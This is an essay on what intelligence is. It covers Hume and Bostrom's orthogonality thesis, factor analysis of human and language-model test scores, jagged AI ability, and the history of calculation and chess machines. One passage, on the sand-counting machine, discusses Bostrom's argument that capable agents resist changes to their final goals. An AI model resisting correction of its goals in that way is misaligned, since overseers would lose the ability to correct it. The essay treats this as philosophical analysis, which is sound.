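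In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction, between "reckoning" and "judgment". Reckoning is calculating with representations of the world, which computers do well. Judgment is deliberation by someone who is committed to the world itself, takes responsibility for getting it right and acts ethically in it. Smith built on the work of the philosopher John Haugeland, who said the trouble with artificial intelligence was that computers don't give a damn. Smith argued that existing methods weren't producing judgment, but he didn't claim that no machine could ever have it.

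For example, suppose a hospital's records give a patient's age as 170. A system that only reckons will use that figure to calculate the dose. Someone with judgment will realise that nobody is 170 and look at the patient. We can test for this judgment by introducing errors into a system's picture of the world and seeing whether it notices them and tries to find out the truth.

Some AI systems now do part of this. When GPT-6 Astra could run code in ARC-AGI-3, it wrote simulations of the games and checked their predictions against what happened. Smith's defenders might answer that Astra checked only because this helped it win, and that it was not committed to the truth. They may be right, but then no result on the test could show that a machine had judgment. The only part of judgment the test can detect is correcting one's picture of the world, which any good predictor has to do anyway.

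### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume denied that reason could choose ends. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought reason can show us what is true and what causes what, but can't make us want anything. He said it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. He thought only beliefs can strictly be unreasonable, though we may loosely call a desire unreasonable if it rests on a false belief or if we choose means that won't work. Better prediction would correct both mistakes.

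Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a similar claim about intelligence. His basic argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. For example, if a programmer reverses a chess program's scoring of positions, the program will look for the quickest way to lose, with the same knowledge of the rules and the same method of looking ahead. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis in three steps. It first argues that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, using AIXI as a theoretical example. It then argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and finally that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly.

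Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that a combination of intelligence and goal may be possible but not easy to build.

The thesis fits well with Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that it doesn't depend on that view. Suppose some beliefs, such as that cruelty is wrong, can motivate people without any desire. An agent with such a belief might still have other desires strong enough to override it, or an agent might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the belief. There might also be minds so alien that they have nothing like our beliefs and desires, and someone might be able to build one that pursued any given goal. Even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands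 them, a brilliant planner might lack the faculty for understanding them.

This last reply depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence includes the ability to understand moral facts, and everyone who understands them is motivated by them, then a perfectly intelligent agent couldn't be indifferent to them. The philosophers Müller and Cannon make a related objection, that the thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence. But Bostrom also claims that skill at prediction and planning can grow without limit in an agent that never comes to care about anything worthwhile, and this claim doesn't depend on how we define intelligence. Critics who prefer a wider definition still have to say whether they think it is false.

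The evidence that a system's goal can be changed without changing its abilities is good but incomplete. The chess program shows this for one narrow skill, and AIXI shows it for an ideal agent that no computer could run. Both have a separate component that defines success, so one can replace the goal and leave everything else alone. Systems that learn from data may have no such component, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, and changing their goals might also change what they can do.

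Defenders of the narrow definition think leaving out ends is an advantage. Suppose a machine can design viruses better than any biologist and is trying to release one. If intelligence required good judgement about ends, we would have to say the machine wasn't very intelligent, although its viruses would be just as deadly. People who want to know what a machine could do, as Bostrom does, need a word for its abilities that doesn't imply that its aims are good.

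The drawback of the narrow definition is that many people will take "intelligence" in its everyday sense and conclude that a superintelligence knows what is good for them, which is the mistake the definition is meant to prevent.

### The machine that counts sand

Bostrom's imaginary machine that counts the sand on Boracay shows how these views differ. Suppose it plans flawlessly. It predicts how much sand each typhoon will carry away, finds the cheapest sieves, and persuades the hotels to close one beach at a time. It has read a lot of moral philosophy to predict how the islanders will react. When one of them asks what the count is for, the machine can tell that she thinks the whole project is absurd and knows which answer will satisfy her, but it keeps counting.

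Bostrom would call the machine highly intelligent, and Hume would find nothing contrary to reason in its goal. Horkheimer would say it has only subjective reason, and Weizenbaum would say it decides but does not choose. Smith's view is harder to guess, because the machine is very careful to get the world right, recounting whenever its records don't match what is on the beach, but only about things that affect the count.

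Aristotle would call the machine clever but not wise, but his reasons fit people better than machines. He thought that what is good differs for humans and fish, and that practical wisdom is about one's own good and the good of one's kind. A man who spent his life counting sand would be missing friendship and a share in running his city, but it isn't obvious what the machine is missing.

People on both sides can agree about what the machine can do and what it will do next. To that extent they are arguing about the meaning of "intelligence", and ordinary usage gives each side some support. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls called him intelligent, which sounds natural. But we also say that clever people waste their lives on stupid things, and we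 sometimes mean that they should have been able to see that those things were stupid.

### Does good prediction require reconsidering one's goals?

There might still be a real disagreement about whether a machine could understand the world well enough to predict it without also being able to reconsider its goals. If that is impossible, any excellent predictor would also have at least some ability to judge what is worth doing.

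One argument for linking intelligence to moral judgement is that human behaviour depends on what people think is right, so a machine has to understand morality to predict it. This is true, but understanding what people value doesn't require sharing their values. A con man has to know what an honest person will feel obliged to do, but knowing this doesn't make him more honest.

Another argument is that good planners constantly reconsider their aims. If a storm sinks its boats, the machine will have to give up the aim of moving sand by sea. A planner that can reconsider using boats could presumably also reconsider counting sand. That seems right, but it would need some standard for deciding. If it judges by its present goal, it will keep counting, because a machine that stopped wanting to count would count less sand. Bostrom argues for this reason that most agents will try to protect their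 final goals from change. He lists some exceptions, such as an agent that might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or one that already has the goal of becoming more compassionate. In these cases too, the agent changes its goals because of something it already wants.

People sometimes revise their deepest aims, but this may be because those aims conflict with other things they want. Someone might give up an obsessive hobby, for example, because it was keeping them from their children. Experiments on AI systems could test this explanation. If reflection works by weighing one goal against others, systems with several conflicting goals should revise them when they have time to reflect, and systems with only one should not. If single-goal systems abandoned pointless goals as they got better at prediction, without being trained to, this would be strong evidence against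 the orthogonality thesis.

An agent that predicts well may learn things that undermine its goal or force it to make the goal more precise. Someone who wants above all to please the god of a volcano will have to find another purpose if they learn that there is no such god. Even the sand counter's goal may turn out to be vague. Much of Boracay's sand is broken coral and shell, so the machine has to decide how large a piece can be and still count as a grain. It could predict what its builders would have said, but that will settle the question only if its goal is to do what they meant. There is no reason to expect the new goal to be more worthwhile than the old one.

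A forecasting test can use the logarithmic score to grade a forecast of how many islanders will call the count a waste of time, but it can't grade the judgement that the count is a waste of time, because no observation will settle that. If there are facts about what is worth doing, a machine could get a perfect score on every forecast without knowing any of them.

Planning may depend on values more than prediction does. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes when surgeons removed a brain tumour. Elliot still did very well on intelligence tests, and in the laboratory he could suggest ways to handle a social problem and predict the likely result of each. But in his own life he made one disastrous decision after another, and he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. Damasio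 thought Elliot had lost the feelings that make some outcomes matter more than others. If he is right, a person who can't weigh consequences can still predict them well, but can't plan a life. A planner therefore needs firm preferences, which the sand counter has, but Elliot's case gives no reason to think they must be good ones.

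## The view that intelligence has no single scale

Damasio's patient Elliot did very well on intelligence tests but couldn't run his own life. Perhaps he was better than an ordinary clerk at some things and worse at others, and there is no further fact about which of them was more intelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this view of minds in general. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition and leaves plenty of room for prediction and planning. But they reject what they call the linear model, the assumption that all intelligent beings fall into at least a rough order from less intelligent to more. People who say that AI will become exponentially more intelligent rely on that assumption, because they need a scale to measure the growth. So someone could accept that intelligence is skill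 at prediction and planning and still deny that any single number measures it.

### Three complaints about the human standard

Most people who rank AI systems compare them with humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel complain that this standard is vague, keeps changing and favours our own species.

The standard for judging intelligence changes because people stop counting a skill as a sign of intelligence once machines acquire it, as they did with chess. The standard also favours our species, since nobody compares AI with apes, which presumably have general intelligence too. Humans learn to speak easily but are bad at abstract logic, slow at arithmetic and quick to forget what they have learned. Marking down a chess program for performing poorly in town is no fairer than marking down humans for performing worse than dolphins in the sea.

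Neither complaint rules out a scale. Anyone who dislikes a changing standard can set a fixed one, and a company that wants to automate its accounts has good reason to compare machines with accountants.

Vagueness is harder to remove, because giving a system an overall score requires someone to sort mental work into types, decide how much each type counts, test the system on all of them and combine the results. One scheme might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel say another, about as plausible, will always give a very different result. Even Legg and Hutter's formula, which covers every computable environment, produces rankings that depend on how one weights those environments.

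Even if the choice of weights is arbitrary, not every comparison has to be. Decathlon officials convert times and distances into points using tables that could easily have been different, and other tables would have reversed some close contests. But an athlete who beats a rival in all ten events scores higher whichever tables are used. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept something similar when they say that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

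The more strongly abilities are correlated, the more comparisons hold regardless of how the abilities are weighted. If people who are good at one mental task are usually good at the others, different weightings will produce much the same ranking. If the abilities are unrelated, the ranking will depend almost entirely on the weights.

### Familiar, strange and savant intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the extent that it resembles human intelligence and "strange" to the extent that it doesn't. The resemblance can be in what a system does or in how it does it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. They consider AI stranger than either, because it did not evolve and has none of an animal's needs. They prefer these terms, which make the comparison with humans explicit, to terms that present a human standard as neutral.

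Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine abilities far above ours with mistakes that few people would make. One of their examples is image classifiers, the programs that label photographs. Researchers can make these programs give a photograph an absurd label by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Critics have inferred that the programs don't understand what they are labelling. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Optical illusions fool people too, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

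This is a fair reply to someone who dismisses a system because of one silly mistake. It is weaker against a long list of mistakes, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that such errors don't show a lack of general intelligence "on their own". They apply the same rule to successes, such as a language model's above-average IQ score.

The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, calls an AI system a "savant" if it is superhuman in at least one respect but lacks some abilities that normal adults have. She puts chatbots such as ChatGPT in this class. The name comes from savant syndrome, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that many autistic people object to that label because it has fed a stereotype about them. Schneider points out that engineers would have to make such a system worse at some things before it matched a normal human. If its weak abilities improve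 while its strong ones stay superhuman, it could go from savant to superintelligence without ever being much like a person. In that case, a humanlike machine would not appear first as a warning.

Her point is compatible with a single scale. A machine could pass an overall human level without having human strengths and weaknesses, just as hikers who take different paths up a mountain all pass the three-quarters mark. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

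### Gardner's several intelligences

This view has some support from the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several intelligences. He originally listed seven: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily, and two for understanding other people and oneself. He relied less on test scores than on evidence that abilities can be lost or developed separately. For example, a stroke may take away a composer's speech but not his ability to compose, and a child may be a musical prodigy but ordinary at everything else.

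This is good evidence that the brain has partly separate systems for these abilities, but it doesn't show that the abilities are unrelated across people. The heart and the lungs are separate organs, and one can fail without the other, but people with strong hearts tend to have good lungs. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences from a later version of Gardner's list. Scores on the more purely intellectual ones were mostly positively correlated, while music and bodily skill were more independent.

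People's scores on different mental tests correlate, and this is the best reason for thinking that a single scale works for people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore rely too heavily on Gardner when they speak of "poor correlations" among human intellectual skills.

### The general factor in people

The psychologist Charles Spearman pointed out in 1904 that people who do well on a vocabulary test tend to do well at spatial puzzles, memory tests and arithmetic too. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports that the average correlation between such tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. At a correlation of 0.5, someone who does better than 84% of people at vocabulary can expect to do better than about 69% at spatial puzzles.

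Factor analysis finds how few underlying quantities could account for a set of correlations. In human test scores, the largest is a general factor, *g*, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation. The rest comes from narrower abilities, the peculiarities of particular tests, and chance. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) describes a common hierarchy that places general ability above more specific ones. It also notes that the ability to solve unfamiliar problems tends to decline with age while vocabulary and other knowledge grow, so even among people a single number leaves out some differences in ability.

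The general factor is a partial answer to the complaint about weights. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5 and are split into two sets of five, people's totals on one set will correlate with their totals on the other at 0.83, although the sets share no tests. If the ten tests correlated at only 0.1, the totals would correlate at 0.36. Two psychologists who disagree completely about which tests to include will therefore still rank most people similarly. The resulting scores also help to predict how people will do at school and at work, and how long they will live.

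It is less clear why the general factor exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the theory that a single mental capacity causes it. Spearman thought there was such a capacity and called it mental energy. Another psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that the pattern could arise without one. If the mind contained 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a random 500 of them, any two tests would share about 250, half of what each one uses, and people's scores on them would correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis would then find a strong general factor even though nobody had any general ability.

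Someone choosing among job applicants doesn't need to care whether Thomson's theory is right. It matters much more if we want to apply the result to machines. If the theory is right, the tests correlate only because of how the small abilities of human minds happen to overlap.

### Forecasting and planning tests in people

If intelligence is prediction and planning, people who do well on ordinary intelligence tests should be better than average at both.

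The best evidence about forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, described in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023). From 2011 to 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence services ran tournaments in which five university groups forecast hundreds of events, such as whether navies would clash in the South China Sea. The agency graded the forecasts by squared error, a proper scoring rule. The Good Judgment Project, one of the five, used volunteer forecasters and won every year. It gave the volunteers psychological tests at the start of each year, and the more accurate forecasters were better at inductive reasoning, numerical reasoning and cognitive control, which includes resisting a tempting first answer.

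This supports a link between intelligence test scores and prediction, but Mellers and colleagues don't say how large the correlations were. Forecasters also did better if they knew more about politics or were more willing to consider that they might be wrong. Training improved accuracy by 6 to 11% a year, and people who discussed the questions in teams beat people who worked alone. An intelligence test would therefore be some help in choosing a forecaster, but a record of past forecasts should help more.

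Psychologists often test planning with puzzles such as the Tower of London, described in *Planning abilities of children*. Three coloured balls sit on three pegs of different heights, and the player has to rearrange them to match a picture, one ball at a time and in as few moves as possible. Shakeel and Goghari (2017), in *Measuring Fluid Intelligence in Healthy Older Adults*, gave a similar puzzle to 93 people over 65, along with Raven's matrices, a standard test of finding the missing piece of a pattern. Scores on the two were correlated, but the sample was small, and any differences in how much the participants had declined with age could alone have produced the correlation.

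*Development and Validation of a Game-Based Assessment for Complex Problem Solving* used Sokoban, a computer game in which the player pushes boxes through a maze and can't pull them back. Students who planned better in Sokoban were also better at applying knowledge in another problem-solving task. The correlation was 0.32, so planning skill in the game accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the other score. Planning skill had no significant correlation with how well the students acquired the knowledge. These results relate two kinds of problem-solving, not planning and *g*, but they are a reason not to treat one planning test as a measure of planning in general.

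Measurement error probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If two abilities really correlate at 0.5, but chance accounts for 40% of the variation in one test's scores and 13% in the other's, the observed correlation will be only about 0.36. But these puzzles last a few minutes and the player can see everything relevant, which is very different from planning a career. The results are fairly weak evidence for a common scale of prediction and planning in people.

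### The general factor in language models

Researchers have repeated Spearman's exercise with AI, using language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) in place of mental tests. They usually find a general factor, often a stronger one than in humans.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variation due to the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
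| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Krakauer, adjusted for release date | 19 | 5 | 77% |

These percentages come from different tests and slightly different methods, so the differences between them mean little. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But *ADELE technical blog* mentions another analysis that found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

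The average correlation between tests in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.73, well above the human figure. They suggest that this is partly because models don't get tired, so a test can have hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance on the scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average was only 0.63. The tests were also rather alike. None involved spatial ability, which is why Ilić and Gignac use the term "artificial general ability" instead of "artificial general intelligence". But even the purely verbal parts of a standard human IQ test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

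Progress over time also explains some of the pattern. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, early language models were bad at everything and later ones are good at most things. Krakauer allowed for this by comparing each model's performance with what its release date would predict. The share due to the first factor fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time accounts for only part of the pattern.

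He also argues that the general factor has been weakening since companies began to release models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contained only four models, and Krakauer calls such results provisional. The newer models also scored close to full marks on some of these tests, which leaves little variation except noise. When he pooled all the models, the factor still accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

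Another of his findings is weaker evidence of specialised abilities than he took it to be. After removing the general factor from five benchmarks, he found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, what remains after removing it has to add up to roughly zero for each model, so a model that is above expectation on one test must be below it on others. That alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. Competition mathematics was associated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, and these particular pairings might still be meaningful.

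### One number for AI models

The research group Epoch AI uses these correlations to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it compares to an IQ. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A statistical procedure estimates all three from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, their expected scores would be 27% and 73%.

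The index allows comparisons between models that may never have been run on the same tests, and it copes with old tests becoming too easy. Epoch AI doesn't set the weight of each benchmark by hand, but it does choose which benchmarks to include, looking for ones that are diverse, economically valuable and widely used. It warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity.

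The correlations behind the index are high. Epoch AI reports a median of 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. It adds that a wide spread of release dates raises these figures.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the common factor is. The first factor it found accounted for about half the variation. A second factor, of borderline statistical significance, distinguished models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

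The first factor has two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at all of them because customers want them all and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a result. A better test would be to give models a task unlike anything in their training and see whether the general factor predicts their scores, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training.

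This dispute resembles the one between Spearman and Thomson, except that companies can choose which abilities to add. If the contingent explanation is right, a model's high scores on twenty benchmarks are weak evidence about an ability that nobody has paid to add.

### Jagged ability

In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that AI ability is "jagged". She writes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. She describes a study in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 190 regardless of the kiwis' size, but every model tested did substantially worse on such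 problems than on the originals.

Newer models may well ignore the irrelevant detail that some of the kiwis were small. Mitchell argues more broadly that tests designed for people rest on assumptions that may not hold for a machine, such as that the test-taker hasn't memorised much of the internet. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A person who had solved the earlier problems could probably have solved the later ones too.

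*Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the report of a workshop she helped to lead, gives her own tentative view that intelligence involves a model of oneself and one's surroundings that generates predictions. But she objects to judging intelligence by a few test scores.

Mitchell's claim that one skill doesn't predict another seems to contradict the correlation of 0.73, but the two are about different things. The correlation compares models with one another, whereas jaggedness is about how a model's strengths and weaknesses compare with a person's. Here are some invented scores on two tests:

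| | Chemistry | Reading clocks in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |
| Ordinary person | 30 | 95 |

The three models' scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so one number ranks the models correctly on both, and factor analysis would find only a general factor. Yet all three are jagged by human standards, and no single number could place the person correctly on both tests. Including the person changes the correlation from 1 to −0.76.

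Haznitrama and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, found something similar when they gave people and models the same tasks. In one test, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and must avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves, and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, but several scored close to zero on a hard version that used pictures. Adding a written description with no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989.

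The people had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information in front of them. A psychologist who read a model's low score on this test in the usual way, as a sign of poor memory, would be wrong about the cause. The human sample was tiny, and the models date from 2025, so their particular weakness may not last. But anybody could make the same mistake in interpretation with a newer model and a different test.

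### Why the correlations may not carry over

People with longer legs usually have longer arms. The same is probably true of kangaroos, but using human proportions to estimate a kangaroo's arm length from its leg length would give a badly wrong answer. A correlation among the members of a group isn't enough to predict the traits of something outside it.

The language models in these studies are quite similar. Nearly all use the same basic design, learn from overlapping text and come from companies that want good results on the same benchmarks. Many of Ilić and Gignac's 591 models were modified versions of one another, even after they removed the closest duplicates. If a new model comes from the same process, its scores on some benchmarks are decent evidence about its scores on others.

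Tests of prediction and planning are much weaker evidence about a system built differently from people. A company could train a machine only on forecasting questions, and it might become the best forecaster in the world yet be unable to plan a weekend trip. We would expect a person who forecast that well to be fairly good at planning, because they would probably have learned to do many other things. Superhuman skill doesn't even guarantee competence throughout one game, since amateurs have found ways to beat Go programs that could defeat any champion.

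So the statistical reply to Chilson and Schwitzgebel succeeds for people, and to a lesser extent for similar language models, but it doesn't give us a scale for comparing people with machines. To find out whether a new kind of machine is good at prediction and planning, researchers have to test it on many kinds of prediction and many kinds of planning, just as psychologists had to test people on many things before they knew that one test could stand in for others.

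Even without a single scale of intelligence, it may be possible to call a machine more intelligent than any human. If it were better than people at every kind of forecast and every kind of plan, it would rank higher however those abilities were weighted. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this unlikely, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI works differently from the brain. This prediction about technology doesn't follow from their argument about scales. A machine can also work very differently from a brain without leaving people any advantage at a task, as pocket calculators do with long division.

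## The view that the measure reflects what automation made valuable

In the eighteenth century, many people thought that being good at long division took much intelligence. Pocket calculators now do it at least as well as people, and few still think so. Some historians and critics suspect that a similar change explains why so many researchers now equate intelligence with prediction and planning. They think ideas of intelligence change with the work that armies, employers and governments want done and the machines available to do it. If they are right, the definition may reflect the needs of the last hundred years more than the nature of minds.

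### How calculation lost its standing

Leonhard Euler, Carl Friedrich Gauss and André-Marie Ampère could all calculate very quickly in their heads, and people told stories about this as an early sign of their genius. By the late nineteenth century, calculating prodigies were performing in vaudeville. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Lorraine Daston explains how the status of mental calculation changed.

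In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony set out to calculate about 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. He had read Adam Smith's account of a pin factory, where each worker does one small part of the work, and decided to divide the calculations in the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight people trained in algebra turned the formulas into sums. Seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic then did the adding and subtracting. According to Antikythera's *The Prehistory of Computation*, these workers were hairdressers whose aristocratic customers had been guillotined.

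The project relied on the "method of differences", which is easiest to see with square numbers:

| Number | Square | Increase from the last square | Increase in the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |

The last column is always 2. To find the next square, a worker adds 2 to 9 to get 11, then adds 11 to 25 to get 36, without needing to know what a square is. Logarithms don't follow as simple a pattern, but over a short stretch a formula of this kind approximates them closely enough. The algebraists therefore had to supply only the starting values for each stretch.

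De Prony reported that the workers of the most limited intelligence produced the sheets with the fewest mistakes. The English mathematician Charles Babbage loved this remark. He reasoned that if people who hardly thought could calculate so reliably, a machine could too. He designed the Difference Engine to carry out the same method with gears, and later the Analytical Engine, which could have followed any program, but he completed neither.

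The remark is weak evidence that calculating takes no thought. There were no intelligence tests in the 1790s, so de Prony was relying on his impressions. Calculating with machines was also still hard work, even though people no longer admired those who did it. Psychologists who studied machine operators on the French railways in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation, and concluded that nobody could keep up the necessary attention for long without a rest.

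Machines can't have started this change, because few people had one. The Arithmometer, the first calculating machine to sell in any numbers, sold only about 500 units between 1821 and 1865. Calculation had already lost much of its standing by then, apparently because employers had found that they could hire people of low status to do it cheaply. Daston argues that when machines did spread, they made the people who calculated seem mechanical, rather than coming to seem intelligent themselves.

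Some of the reasons people gave for the change were good. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies and set one of them against four cashiers from a Paris department store. The best cashier beat him at multiplying by small numbers, though he beat them all on longer problems. Binet concluded that the prodigies' real gifts were memory and attention. Other writers pointed out that few great mathematicians were prodigies and even fewer prodigies became great mathematicians. But some wrongly inferred that people who calculated well must have mechanical minds because machines could calculate too. A person and a machine can do the same task in different ways, as a portrait painter and a camera do when they record a face.

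Skill at calculation also remained a better sign of intelligence than is commonly assumed. The widely used Wechsler intelligence tests have long included mental arithmetic, and people who do well on that part tend to do well on the others.

Meanwhile, automation made planning how to calculate more valuable, for reasons that had nothing to do with what intelligence is. The British office that produced the *Nautical Almanac*, a book of astronomical tables for sailors, used to tell one man to "do the Moon Transit" and get the finished tables four or five months later. In the 1930s it brought in machines and divided the same job among six or seven people, who needed 100 to 120 sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators took 20 to 30% of the total effort. Daston calls the skill of organising this work "analytical intelligence" and considers it a rehearsal for operations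 research and computer programming.

### From aiming guns to solving problems

During the Second World War, researchers developed mathematical methods for both prediction and planning. Suppose a bomber flies at 100 metres per second and an anti-aircraft shell takes 20 seconds to reach it. If the plane flies straight, the gunner must aim 2 kilometres ahead of it, but pilots under fire swerve. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, and the engineer Julian Bigelow looked for statistical regularities in the swerving, and worked out how to weight a plane's past positions to minimise the expected squared error of the prediction.

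Their device did little better than a simpler one and the armed forces never used it, but it had much more influence on ideas about the mind. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth classified behaviour partly by how much prediction it requires. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict the paths of both the stone and the target. The three men suggested that humans might be capable of higher orders of prediction than other mammals. Wiener later named the study of control and communication in animals and machines "cybernetics". Tjøstheim and Stephens's argument about the lion and the antelope is similar.

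Planning had a similar history. Operations research began when scientists used mathematics to help commanders choose between plans. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues studied the losses of merchant ships crossing the Atlantic in convoys, and recommended larger convoys. A convoy with four times as many ships, covering four times the area, has a boundary only twice as long for its escorts to guard. After the war George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, developed linear programming, a general method for finding the best plan when resources are limited. "Program" was the military word for a schedule of training and supplies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about consistent preferences, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to support their definition of intelligence, comes from the same decade.

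Allen Newell and Herbert Simon brought planning into AI. Simon had studied how officials choose means to their organisations' ends, and Newell worked for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force. In 1957 they and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, which used a method called means-ends analysis:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find the most important difference.
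2. Look up an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is possible, take it and start again.
4. If it isn't, make it a new goal to bring about the conditions that the action requires.

Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between his current situation and his goal is distance, which a car can reduce, but his car won't start. It needs a new battery, so he makes getting one his new goal and goes to the repair shop.

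Their evidence for this account of thinking was better than its military background might suggest. They asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems, and found that the students' steps often resembled the program's. But logic problems have definite goals and a fixed set of permitted moves, so they suit means-ends analysis unusually well. The students' thinking might have resembled the program's much less if they had been considering a question without these features, such as whether to study logic.

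Not all AI researchers accepted that planning was the core of intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum argued in 1977 that experts solve problems more because of what they know than because of how they reason. He and his colleagues interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules for a program. Most researchers later gave up on this approach too and turned to machine learning, where the main aim is accurate prediction. The computers available at the time can't easily explain these theories of intelligence on their own, because researchers with similar computers disagreed so much.

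### Chess before and after Deep Blue

People treated chess as a test of the mind long before anyone programmed a computer to play it. Benjamin Franklin recommended it in the eighteenth century as training in foresight, and Binet discussed chess players and calculating prodigies in the same book. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Claude Shannon had been more careful in 1950, when he wrote that a machine that played well would force us either to accept that thinking can be mechanised or to narrow our concept of thinking.

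Many people chose to narrow their idea of intelligence to exclude what machines could do. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in 1996, a year before it won a match, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as a plane can fly without flapping its wings.

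Hofstadter had learned something from Deep Blue, though his response may look like moving the goalposts. He had believed that nothing could play chess superbly without many other abilities, and Deep Blue showed that this was false by examining about 200 million positions a second. Good said in the 1960s, when no machine could challenge a strong player, that some ways of winning would be hollow, so his objection deserves more trust than one thought of after a machine had won.

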